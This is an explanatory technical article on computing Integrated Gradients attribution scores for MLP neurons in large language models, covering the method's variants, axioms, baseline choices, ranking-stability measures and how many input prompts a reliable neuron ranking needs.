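# Integrated Gradients for Neurons in Large Language Models: How Many Inputs It Needs and How Stable Its Rankings Are

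## Neurons, attribution scores and what "sample" means

Integrated Gradients (IG) estimates how much each part of a neural network contributes to a chosen output. Its inventors designed it for inputs, such as pixels in an image or words in a sentence, and researchers later extended it to the units inside a network. In a large language model those units are often neurons, and a single model can have hundreds of thousands of them. The estimate for each neuron is a number called its attribution score. Researchers use these scores to find the few neurons behind a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or refusing a harmful request.

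Researchers usually average the scores over a limited number of prompts. A different set of prompts can change the ranking of neurons, and so can a coarser calculation on the same prompts. The number of prompts a ranking needs depends partly on statistics and partly on what the scores measure.

### Neurons in a transformer

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between token positions, and the MLP processes each position on its own. Every position has a vector of numbers, and each block adds its output to that vector.

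The MLP first expands the vector into a much longer one. A final weight matrix, the down-projection, then shrinks the long vector back to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of the long vector, just before the down-projection, and its value at a given token is its activation. In the gated MLPs of many recent models, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, the activation of neuron j is a product of two terms:

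h_j = SiLU(g_j · x) × (u_j · x)

In this formula, x is the incoming vector, g_j and u_j are the neuron's two sets of incoming weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that shrinks negative numbers towards zero. The neuron also has a fixed outgoing vector v_j, and the MLP's output is the sum of h_j × v_j over all its neurons. Setting a neuron to zero therefore removes only its term from the sum.

Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers, and the long vector in each MLP has 14,336 coordinates (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The model therefore has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. Each neuron has its own activation at every token position, so a 20-token prompt produces about 9.2 million activations.

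Published studies count different units as neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the definition above. When they instead scored the MLP's outputs after the down-projection, they needed about 100 times as many units to account for the same behaviour. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, score the gate term g_j · x and also include units from the attention blocks. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, report that the top 0.5% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B is 5,570 neurons, which implies a total of about 1.11 million. That total fits a count of both incoming MLP projections plus the attention blocks' query, key and value outputs. The top 0.5% of neurons in the same model can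 therefore be more than twice as many units in one paper as in another.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

Attribution needs a single number that rises or falls with the behaviour. That number comes from the model's logits, the scores it computes for every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Arora and colleagues study subject-verb agreement with prompts such as "The parents", where the right continuation is "are" and the wrong one is "is". Their metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If the two logits were 14.2 and 11.7, the metric would be 2.5, meaning the model gives "are" about twelve times the probability of "is" (e^2.5 ≈ 12.2).

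Other studies differentiate the probability of the correct answer (as Onami and colleagues do) or its logarithm. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares three options: the log probability of the model's top prediction, the log probability of the actual next token, and the margin between the top two predictions. The choice affects which neurons score highly. A neuron that promotes verbs in general raises both "are" and "is", so it can score highly on the log probability of "are" but close to zero on the difference between "are" and "is".

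The gradient of the metric with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the metric changes as the neuron's activation changes. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. Ablation measures a neuron's effect directly, by replacing its activation with zero, its mean over a dataset or its value on another prompt, then running the model again and recording the change. *NEAT* (2025) describes one such measure, the log probability of the top-predicted token with the neuron intact minus that token's log probability with the neuron ablated.

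Ablation is the more trustworthy of the two but takes far more compute, because each neuron needs its own run on every prompt. Ablating every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts would take about 138 million runs. Yamamoto and colleagues show that a neuron's activation multiplied by its gradient is a first-order estimate of the drop that zero ablation would cause. With an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.3, the estimated drop is 0.6. This assumes that the gradient stays at 0.3 as the activation falls to zero, but in a nonlinear model the gradient often changes. IG therefore averages the gradient at several points between the activation and zero.

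### From scores to a set of neurons

Most studies follow the same procedure as Arora and colleagues, who studied the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 pairs of prompts for each of four types of sentence. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They computed an IG score for every neuron on every pair, averaged each neuron's scores over the pairs, ranked the neurons and kept the k highest. They then tested the selection on 40 pairs not used for scoring, by ablating everything outside the top k and measuring how much of the logit difference remained. They also ran the opposite test, ablating only the selected neurons.

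Researchers can also turn a neuron up. In a separate experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the model, Arora and colleagues took one neuron in layer 23 and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, while the model answered questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their examples. (They had found it with another score, relevance patching, and not with IG.)

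A sensible version of the procedure also silences randomly chosen units as a control. Onami and colleagues, who score units by gradient × activation, compared silencing the top 0.5% of units with silencing the same number at random. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 83% to zero with the top units silenced, but only to 80% with the random ones. The control is noisier than this result suggests, since random silencing alone lowered the same model's accuracy on LEXam, a set of Swiss law questions, from 35% to about 10%.

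Studies combine scores across inputs in different ways. Zhang and colleagues note that some studies average the absolute values of the scores. A neuron that scores +2 on one prompt and −2 on the next has a plain average of zero but an absolute average of 2. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), which applies IG to grammar in Llama 3, ranks the neurons in each layer separately for each input, keeps the top 5%, and then selects the neurons that appear most often, without averaging scores. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues use gradient × activation only to list candidates. They choose the final neurons by editing the model and counting how often its full answers still get stuck in repetition.

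### Three quantities called "samples"

The word "sample" causes real confusion in this literature, because it can refer to any of three numbers.

The number of inputs, N, is how many prompts or pairs of prompts go into the average. The number of integration steps, m, is how many points IG uses between the baseline (the reference activation, often zero) and the actual activation. A third count is the number of token positions, or of generated answers, that a study scores for each prompt. One experiment in *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) involves all three counts: 128 passages, each up to 128 tokens long, with 16 integration steps.

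These numbers have different effects, and a large value of one cannot make up for a small value of another. Raising m makes the score on a given prompt more exact, but if the neuron matters only on that prompt, the score will still be unrepresentative. Raising N reduces the influence of any one prompt, but it does not remove an integration error that pushes every prompt's score in the same direction.

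Token positions are harder to classify because studies combine them in different ways. Suppose a neuron scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 at three positions. Lazaridis and colleagues would add the scores to get 1.1, while Yamamoto and colleagues would keep the maximum, 0.9. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at different positions as separate units, so their ranking would have three entries for it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* uses only the position where the model makes its prediction. None of these methods turns one prompt into three independent ones, because the positions share the same text.

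Generated answers raise a similar problem. Lazaridis and colleagues test each edited model on 128 generations, from eight prompts, eight random seeds and two modes of reasoning. But the original neuron ranking came from one captured generation per model, so N was 1 for the ranking.

### Measures of stability

The Jaccard index compares the top-k neurons from two rankings, such as those computed on two different sets of prompts. It is the number of neurons the two top-k sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two top-100 sets with 80 neurons in common have a Jaccard index of 80/120, or 0.67. The index expected by chance depends on k. Two random sets of 100 out of 458,752 neurons would almost never share a neuron, while two random sets that each contain 30% of all neurons would have an index of about 0.18.

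The Spearman correlation compares the complete rankings. It runs from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of neurons and d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks. If only the top two of five neurons swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

With hundreds of thousands of neurons, the Spearman correlation can be high even when the top of the list changes completely. If the top 100 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B traded places with the next 100 and all other ranks stayed the same, the Jaccard index of the two top-100 sets would be zero, but the Spearman correlation would be below 1 by only about one part in eight billion. The Jaccard index is therefore more useful for anyone who plans to ablate the top 100.

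The bootstrap uses a single set of prompts to estimate how much a result would vary with other prompts. The researcher draws a new set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others drop out. If a neuron scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on five prompts, its mean is 4. One redraw might be 2, 2, 3, 10 and 10, with a mean of 5.4, and another 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2.2. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times per dataset for scores assigned to connections between components. They repeated the whole selection each time and compared the resulting sets by Jaccard index. Because the bootstrap only reuses the original prompts, it can't show what happens with a different template if those prompts all follow the same one.

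The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. A neuron with scores of 1, 3, 1 and 3 has a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a CV of 0.5. With scores of −1, 3, −1 and 3, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 2 and the CV is 2. The mean is still positive, even though the neuron works against the behaviour on half the prompts. The CV grows without limit as the mean approaches zero, so it is most informative for neurons with a clear average effect.

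### Repeatable and right

All four measures concern only whether a ranking is repeatable. Testing whether the high-ranked neurons affect the behaviour requires an intervention. Méloux and colleagues therefore report both the overlap between the selected sets and how often the selected part of the model gives a different answer from the whole model.

Eswar and colleagues found that a method's rankings can be stable but still a poor guide to which parts of a model matter. They ranked rows of weight matrices, including rows in the attention blocks, rather than neurons as defined above. One of their methods ranks rows by mean absolute activation, without using gradients. On Llama 3.1 8B, its rankings from 8 and from 128 passages had a Spearman correlation of 0.994. They then deleted the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important, which should do little harm if the ranking is right.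 They measured the harm by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 98 when they used IG to rank the rows and 139,874 when they used mean activation. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), so deleting rows by mean activation made the model worse than uniform guessing.

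Using more passages would not have fixed that method. Averaging over more inputs brings a score closer to its long-run value, but that value is still wrong if the score measures the wrong thing.

Two rankings can disagree without either being wrong. When Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests, IG and another attribution method chose largely different rows, and removing either set produced refusals. They conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusal. A top-k set that passes a causal test may therefore not be the only set that would pass.

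## How Integrated Gradients is computed for a neuron

Researchers have adapted IG to neurons in several ways, which can give the same neuron different scores on the same prompt. The methods differ mainly in whether they vary the model's input, a whole layer of neurons, or one neuron alone along the path.

### The original formula

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat a network as a function F that turns a list of input values x into one number, such as an image's score for "fireboat". They compare x with a baseline x′ that carries no signal, such as a black image, and follow the straight line from x′ to x. The score for input i is

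IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance that input i travels. In practice a computer replaces the integral with an average over m points, which is inaccurate if m is too small:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

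Averaging the gradient along the path solves a problem called saturation, in which the output stops changing with an input that has already had its effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so multiplying the input by its gradient gives x a score of 0, although x raised the output from 0 to 1. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives an IG score of 1.

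A single gradient can also give a neuron too much credit, as *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out. Suppose the output is max(0, h − 1) and the neuron's activation h is 1.1. The output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so gradient × activation gives 1.1. IG instead averages the gradient as h goes from 0 to 1.1. The gradient is 1 for only the last eleventh of that path and 0 before it, so IG gives the correct value, 1.1 × 1/11 = 0.1.

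### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from the oddities of the model it was explaining. They therefore justified IG by listing properties that any good method should have:

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
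- Sensitivity (b): a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

Completeness matters most in practice. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. If a logit difference is 2.5 on a prompt and 0.3 at the baseline, the scores must add up to 2.2. A sum of 1.8 suggests that m is too small. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of a score a meaning. For example, a score of 0.4 represents 0.4 units of the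 output.

Other methods also satisfy completeness, because each curve from x′ to x gives its own complete set of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats symmetric features equally. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) found problems in the original uniqueness claims and repaired them with another axiom. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that even the repaired proofs each fix in advance which kinds of method are candidates.

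Methods that average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms as IG but give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole line from baseline to input. The Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the features could switch from their baseline values to their input values, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two is somewhat subjective.

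### Versions for neurons inside the network

Dhamdhere and colleagues kept the path in the space of inputs and asked how much of each input's score flows through a given neuron y. They called the answer conductance. By the chain rule, it is

Cond_y(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂x_i) dα

with both derivatives taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The conductances of all the neurons in a hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), provided that everything the input contributes passes through that layer. A transformer's MLP does not meet this condition. Each block adds its output to a running vector, so part of the signal bypasses the MLP, and the conductances of one MLP's neurons need not add up to the full change.

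Computed in this form, conductance was slow enough that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a cheaper form that is exactly equivalent. As α increases, each input moves at the constant rate x_i − x′_i. The sum over inputs of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂y/∂x_i is therefore the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes, dy/dα. This removes the sum over inputs:

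Cond_y(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα ≈ Σ_k ∂F(x_k)/∂y × (y(x_k) − y(x_{k−1}))

Here x_k is the k-th of the m points on the path and x_0 is the baseline. Each step multiplies the gradient at x_k by the change in the neuron's activation from x_{k-1} to x_k. Shrikumar and colleagues named this form Neuron Integrated Gradients.

*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) uses this form on models that read a search query and a passage together and score how well they match. Two other versions are more common elsewhere.

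One of them comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, who score the connections between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They call their method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Arora and colleagues call the version for a single unit IG-inputs:

IGinputs_y = (y(x) − y(x′)) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂F(x_k)/∂y

IG-inputs uses the same path as conductance, but it averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the neuron's total change in activation. Suppose m is 2, and a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second. The gradients at the two points are 1.0 and 0.2. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in that step and adds the results, which gives 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient, 0.6, by the total change,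 1.0, which gives 0.60. Arora and colleagues consider the IG-inputs formula misspecified, but a reasonable approximation to conductance when the neuron's activation changes at a fairly steady rate.

Both versions run the model on blends of two inputs. They blend the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model, because no sentence lies halfway between "The parents" and "The parent".

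Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoid this by blending activations. They run the model on the actual prompt and replace a unit's activation with values between those it takes on two contrasting prompts. Most of their units are features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-describe a model's activations, but they also score neurons for comparison. Arora and colleagues use this version, IG-activations, for their neuron rankings:

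IGactivations_y = (y(x) − y(x′)) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂F(x; y = y_k)/∂y

where y_k = y(x′) + (k/m)(y(x) − y(x′)). The notation "x; y = y_k" means that the model reads prompt x while the researcher sets the neuron to y_k.

Arora and colleagues include the factor 1/m in their main text but omit it from the formulas for IG-inputs and IG-activations in their appendix. Marks and colleagues also omit it from their printed formula. Taken literally, these formulas make every score m times too large. The ranking would stay the same, but completeness would fail, and a fixed cut-off score would select more neurons.

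The version best known from work on factual knowledge is older. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a Google model that fills in a masked word. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they score each MLP neuron by

Attr(w) = w̄ × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂P((k/m) × w̄)/∂w

Here w̄ is the neuron's actual activation at the masked position, P is the probability of the correct answer, and m is 20. The baseline is zero, so the method needs no contrasting prompt. Marks and colleagues switch to a zero baseline when they have only single prompts, as do Arora and colleagues. With that baseline, the version in Arora and colleagues differs from that of Dai and colleagues mainly in explaining a difference between two logits instead of a probability.

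### Two neurons that can replace each other

An example shows why it matters what changes along the path. Suppose the output is F = min(1, h₁ + h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two neurons. Both activations are 1 on the prompt and 0 at the baseline, so either neuron alone can bring the output to its maximum of 1.

If both neurons move together from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output's gradient with respect to each neuron is 1 until they reach 0.5, and 0 after that. Each neuron's average gradient is 0.5 and it moves a distance of 1, so it scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output.

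If h₁ moves from 0 to 1 while h₂ stays at 1, the output stays at 1, so the gradient is zero throughout and h₁ scores 0. By symmetry, h₂ also scores 0. Ablation gives the same scores, since setting either neuron alone to zero leaves the output at 1. Gradient × activation at (1, 1) also gives 0, because the output has already saturated.

In the opposite case, both neurons are necessary, as in F = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). The output is again 1 at (1, 1), but it falls to 0 if either neuron is set to 0.

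| Score for each neuron | Either is enough: min(1, h₁ + h₂) | Both are needed: max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, both neurons moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IG, one neuron moving while the other stays at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablation of one neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × activation at (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Moving the neurons together gives scores that total 1 in both cases, but these scores don't distinguish the cases. Ablation scores do, but they total 0 in one case and 2 in the other, even though the output is 1 in both.

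### The dispute over completeness

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, recommends IG in its forum post *Interpretability* for measuring how strongly a unit in one layer influences a unit in the next. The post lists completeness among its requirements. It also requires that if a researcher rotates a layer's axes so that one axis points along the activation vector, that axis should receive all the attribution. The straight line is the only path that meets this second requirement. Apollo Research justifies the requirement by arguing that hidden layers have no obviously natural axes. This argument is weaker for neurons as defined here, because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which Arora and colleagues suggest makes individual neurons meaningful units.

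One commenter was sceptical of IG as a whole. They saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline, did not think anyone needed completeness, and doubted that any sensible method could provide it. Someone replied that completeness is a form of normalisation, and that scores are hardly attributions if nothing limits them. This person was open to counterarguments and did not claim that IG was the one correct method.

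In the two-neuron example, when either neuron is enough, completeness requires a method to divide a credit of 1 between them, even though removing either one alone changes nothing. This split is reasonable for explaining how the model produced its output, but misleading for predicting what would happen without h₁.

Sharing credit between the two neurons helps when choosing a top-k set. Single-neuron ablation would score both at zero and leave both off the list, even though removing the pair destroys the output. However, completeness does not guarantee shared credit, because it fixes only the total of the scores, and the ranking depends on how the method divides that total. For example, a path that moves h₁ first and h₂ second also satisfies completeness, but it gives h₁ a score of 1 and h₂ a score of 0.

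### Moving one neuron or a whole layer

The match between one-neuron IG and ablation in the table is no coincidence. Let g(t) be the output when the neuron's activation is t, with all later layers recomputed and everything else unchanged. If the neuron moves from h′ to h, its exact IG score is

(h − h′) × ∫₀¹ g′(h′ + α(h − h′)) dα = g(h) − g(h′)

The right-hand side is the output with the neuron intact minus the output with the neuron at its baseline, which is the ablation effect. The equation holds however nonlinear g is. It is completeness applied to a single variable, a case that Sundararajan and colleagues mention in passing. With a zero baseline, the score equals the effect of zero ablation, and with the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt as the baseline, it equals the effect of substituting that activation.

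One-neuron IG would therefore be a slow way to approximate a number that one extra forward pass gives exactly. Another commenter on the Apollo Research post asked whether this made IG slower than ablation, and was told that IG is slower for a single interaction but can be faster for many, because one backward pass gives the gradients for a whole layer.

The formulas in Dai and colleagues and in Arora and colleagues change one neuron at a time, but the amount of computing they report is too small for that. Dai and colleagues almost certainly changed a whole layer at a time. Their BERT model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. With 20 steps and nine prompts, changing each neuron separately would take about 6.6 million gradient evaluations. They report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which would require about 500,000 evaluations per second. Changing a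 whole layer at a time would take only 2,160 evaluations.

Arora and colleagues report that IG takes 10 backward passes. Computing it separately for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with 10 steps each, would take about 4.6 million passes for a single token position. Arora and colleagues' code builds on that of Marks and colleagues, who compute scores in parallel for all units that do not depend on one another. Hanna and colleagues describe this procedure as handling one sublayer at a time, with m forward passes for each.

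Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, but moving them together can still change their scores. In the two-neuron example, moving both raises each score from 0 to 0.5 because their effects combine later in the network. Scores from a whole-layer path are therefore shares of the effect of ablating the whole layer, not estimates of the effect of ablating one neuron alone. Shrikumar and colleagues similarly note that conductance scores add up to the effect of ablating every neuron in the layer, but that this equality does not hold for a subset.

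Two experiments fit this account. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores with the effects of ablating single units in Inception, an image classifier. Each unit was a filter, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. Over 100 images, the correlation with the ablation effects was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient × activation. The researchers had expected this test to favour gradient × activation, because ablating one unit at a time resembles taking a gradient.

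Hanna and colleagues found something similar for connections in GPT-2 small. Rankings from EAP-IG agreed less with one-at-a-time interventions than single-gradient rankings did. But on many tasks, the circuits EAP-IG selected preserved more of the model's behaviour when the researchers replaced everything outside them. Moving many components together could explain both findings, although neither study tested this. A low correlation with single-neuron ablation is therefore weak evidence against a score for selecting groups.

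How well the method works also depends on how much of the model changes at once. Hanna and colleagues compared three versions on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Blending the input embeddings, which changes the activations of every component in every layer, worked about as well as the sublayer-by-sublayer version of Marks and colleagues and was faster. The third version, from the AutoCircuit library, blends the activations of all components at once, even though later ones depend on earlier ones. It did worse than blending the embeddings on five of the six tasks.

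### Choices that change a ranking

Even with exact integration and unlimited prompts, four other choices can change which neurons come first.

A neuron's score depends on the baseline. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2.0 on "The parents" and 1.9 on "The parent", while neuron B has 0.6 and −0.2. Both have a constant gradient of 0.5. With a zero baseline, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.3. With "The parent" as the baseline, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.4. A zero baseline favours neurons that are strongly active on the prompt, including those that are active on any similar prompt, while a contrasting prompt as the baseline counts only the difference in activation between the two prompts.

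No rule determines which baseline to use. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article about image models, treats the baseline as a hyperparameter, a setting that the user has to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and produces an output near zero. For text they use all-zero embeddings, which do not correspond to any valid text. Vast and colleagues replace the part of the input they are studying with padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equal in length. Apollo Research also considered average activations, but the average activation of one layer is usually not what that layer would compute from the average activation of the layer before. Apollo Research had not found a principled way to choose a baseline when it published the post.

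When the output metric is a token's probability, a neuron that adds the same amount to the token's logit on two prompts can have a much smaller gradient on the prompt where that probability is close to 1. If the other logits stay fixed, a small rise in the logit raises the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. IG reduces this effect because its path usually passes through points where the probability is further from 1, but the scores still cannot add up to more than 1.

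Hanna and colleagues use logit differences for tasks with one right answer and probability differences for tasks with several. They avoid probabilities where they can, because earlier work had found that probabilities can hide components that work against the behaviour. Vast and colleagues explain the difference between the model's scores for a relevant passage and an irrelevant one, which gives less weight to neurons that raise the score of every passage.

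A neuron can have a different score at each token position, so researchers must also choose which positions to count and whether to add them up. Dai and colleagues score neurons only at the masked position. Vast and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over all tokens. Marks and colleagues keep positions separate when every prompt follows the same template, and add them up when the prompts are free text. Suppose one neuron scores 0.1 at each of 20 positions, and another scores 0.9 at the last position and 0 elsewhere. The first neuron ranks higher if scores are added over positions (2.0 to 0.9), but the second ranks higher if only the last position counts (0.9 to 0.1).

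The last choice is how to treat the sign of a score. Hanna and colleagues select connections by absolute score. They note that selecting the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs the task better but leaves out components that matter because they reduce performance. The sign also depends on a convention. Arora and colleagues subtract the baseline activation from the actual one, and Marks and colleagues do the reverse, so a neuron's score for the same metric has opposite signs under the two conventions.

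Neuron rankings can also depend on whether a study takes absolute values before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose neuron A scores 4, −4 and 1 on three prompts, and neuron B scores −1 on all three. The signed averages are 0.33 and −1, so B ranks higher if the study takes absolute values after averaging. If it takes them first, the averages are 3 and 1, and A ranks higher.

Apollo Research found that positive and negative scores could cancel out when averaged, so it used the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared score. This measure no longer satisfies completeness, and it gives extra weight to rare large scores. For example, a neuron that scores 10 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a root mean square of 1 and a plain average of 0.1. A neuron that scores 0.5 on every prompt has 0.5 for both, so it ranks below the first neuron by root mean square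 but above it by plain average.

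## What statistics predicts about the number of inputs

A neuron's average score over N prompts is an estimate of its average over all prompts of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for how far such an estimate is likely to be from the true value. Miller wrote them for a language model's average score on test questions, but they work equally well for a neuron's average score on prompts.

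If the prompts are independent draws from a large population and the neuron's scores have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average over N prompts is σ/√N. The true average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

### Telling two neurons apart

A ranking depends on the differences between scores. Suppose two neurons have true averages that differ by Δ, and standard deviations σ1 and σ2. On each prompt, the difference between their scores has variance σ1² + σ2² − 2cov, where cov is the covariance of the two scores. The standard error of the average difference is the square root of that variance divided by √N. For Δ to equal z standard errors, N must be

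N = z²(σ1² + σ2² − 2cov)/Δ²

If two neurons have independent scores with averages of 0.010 and 0.008 and a CV of 1, their standard deviations are also 0.010 and 0.008. The variance of the difference between their scores is 0.000164, which is 41 times the squared difference between their averages (Δ² = 0.000004). With z = 1.96, the number of inputs N is 3.84 × 41, or about 158.

With 158 inputs, the two neurons are ranked in the right order about 97.5% of the time. With only 10 inputs, this falls to about 69%, compared with 50% by chance. Even with 158 inputs, the measured gap is noisy and falls short of 1.96 standard errors in half of all experiments. Detecting the gap 80% of the time requires an N of about 320, calculated by replacing z with 1.96 + 0.84, as in Miller's sample-size formula.

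Both neurons receive scores on the same prompts, so their scores are often correlated. If some prompts raise both scores, the covariance is positive and the gap is easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that perfect correlation can reduce the variance of a difference to zero. The table shows how N changes in the example.

| CV of both neurons | Correlation between their scores | N for a gap of 1.96 standard errors | N to detect the gap 80% of the time |
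|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 158 | 322 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 81 | 165 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 21 | 42 |

The smallest values are optimistic, because the formula assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, which may not hold for a few dozen inputs. A negative correlation increases the number of inputs needed. This can happen when each neuron is active mainly on prompts where the other is inactive, and a correlation of −0.5 raises the first row's 158 to 235. The CVs in the table are realistic, since Méloux and colleagues measured values from about 0.5 to above 1 for connections in GPT-2 small.

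The formula also assumes that inputs are independent, but prompts from the same template usually are not. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, as if the test had about a ninth as many independent questions. If prompts come in equal groups of c, and any two scores in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (c − 1)ρ. For 300 prompts split equally among 10 templates, with ρ = 0.2, that factor is 6.8, so the average is about as precise as one from 44 independent prompts.

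Adding prompts helps more than scoring more generated answers per prompt. Miller splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers, and repeated answers reduce only the second part. A score computed from the logits of a fixed prompt doesn't involve random answers, so only more prompts can reduce its sampling error.

### Ranking hundreds of thousands of neurons

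With many neurons, some will rank highly by luck. Suppose n neurons have no true effect and their averages are pure noise with the same standard error. The chance that one of them lands more than t standard errors above zero falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so the expected number above t is roughly n × e^(−t²/2). This number drops to 1 when t = √(2 ln n). For the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, that is 5.1 standard errors. (The approximation is slightly too high, and the expected maximum is nearer 4.7.)

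Suppose each neuron's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01. With 100 inputs, the standard error is 0.001. A neuron with a true average of 0.003 is three standard errors above zero, which would be convincing if it were the only neuron tested. But about 620 neurons with no effect would score higher by chance, so it would probably miss a top-100 list. With 400 inputs, the standard error is 0.0005, so the neuron is six standard errors above zero and would probably rank above all the neurons with no effect.

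The same problem affects comparisons between neurons. To keep the overall error rate at 5% across 458,752 comparisons, a standard correction raises z from 1.96 to about 5.3. This increases the number of inputs needed in the first example from 158 to about 1,160. The correction is conservative, and few studies need every comparison to be right.

The standard deviation varies among real neurons. A neuron that is almost inactive on every prompt has a very small standard error, so it won't reach the top of the ranking by luck. Neurons that do reach the top by luck are more likely to have large positive and negative scores that nearly cancel.

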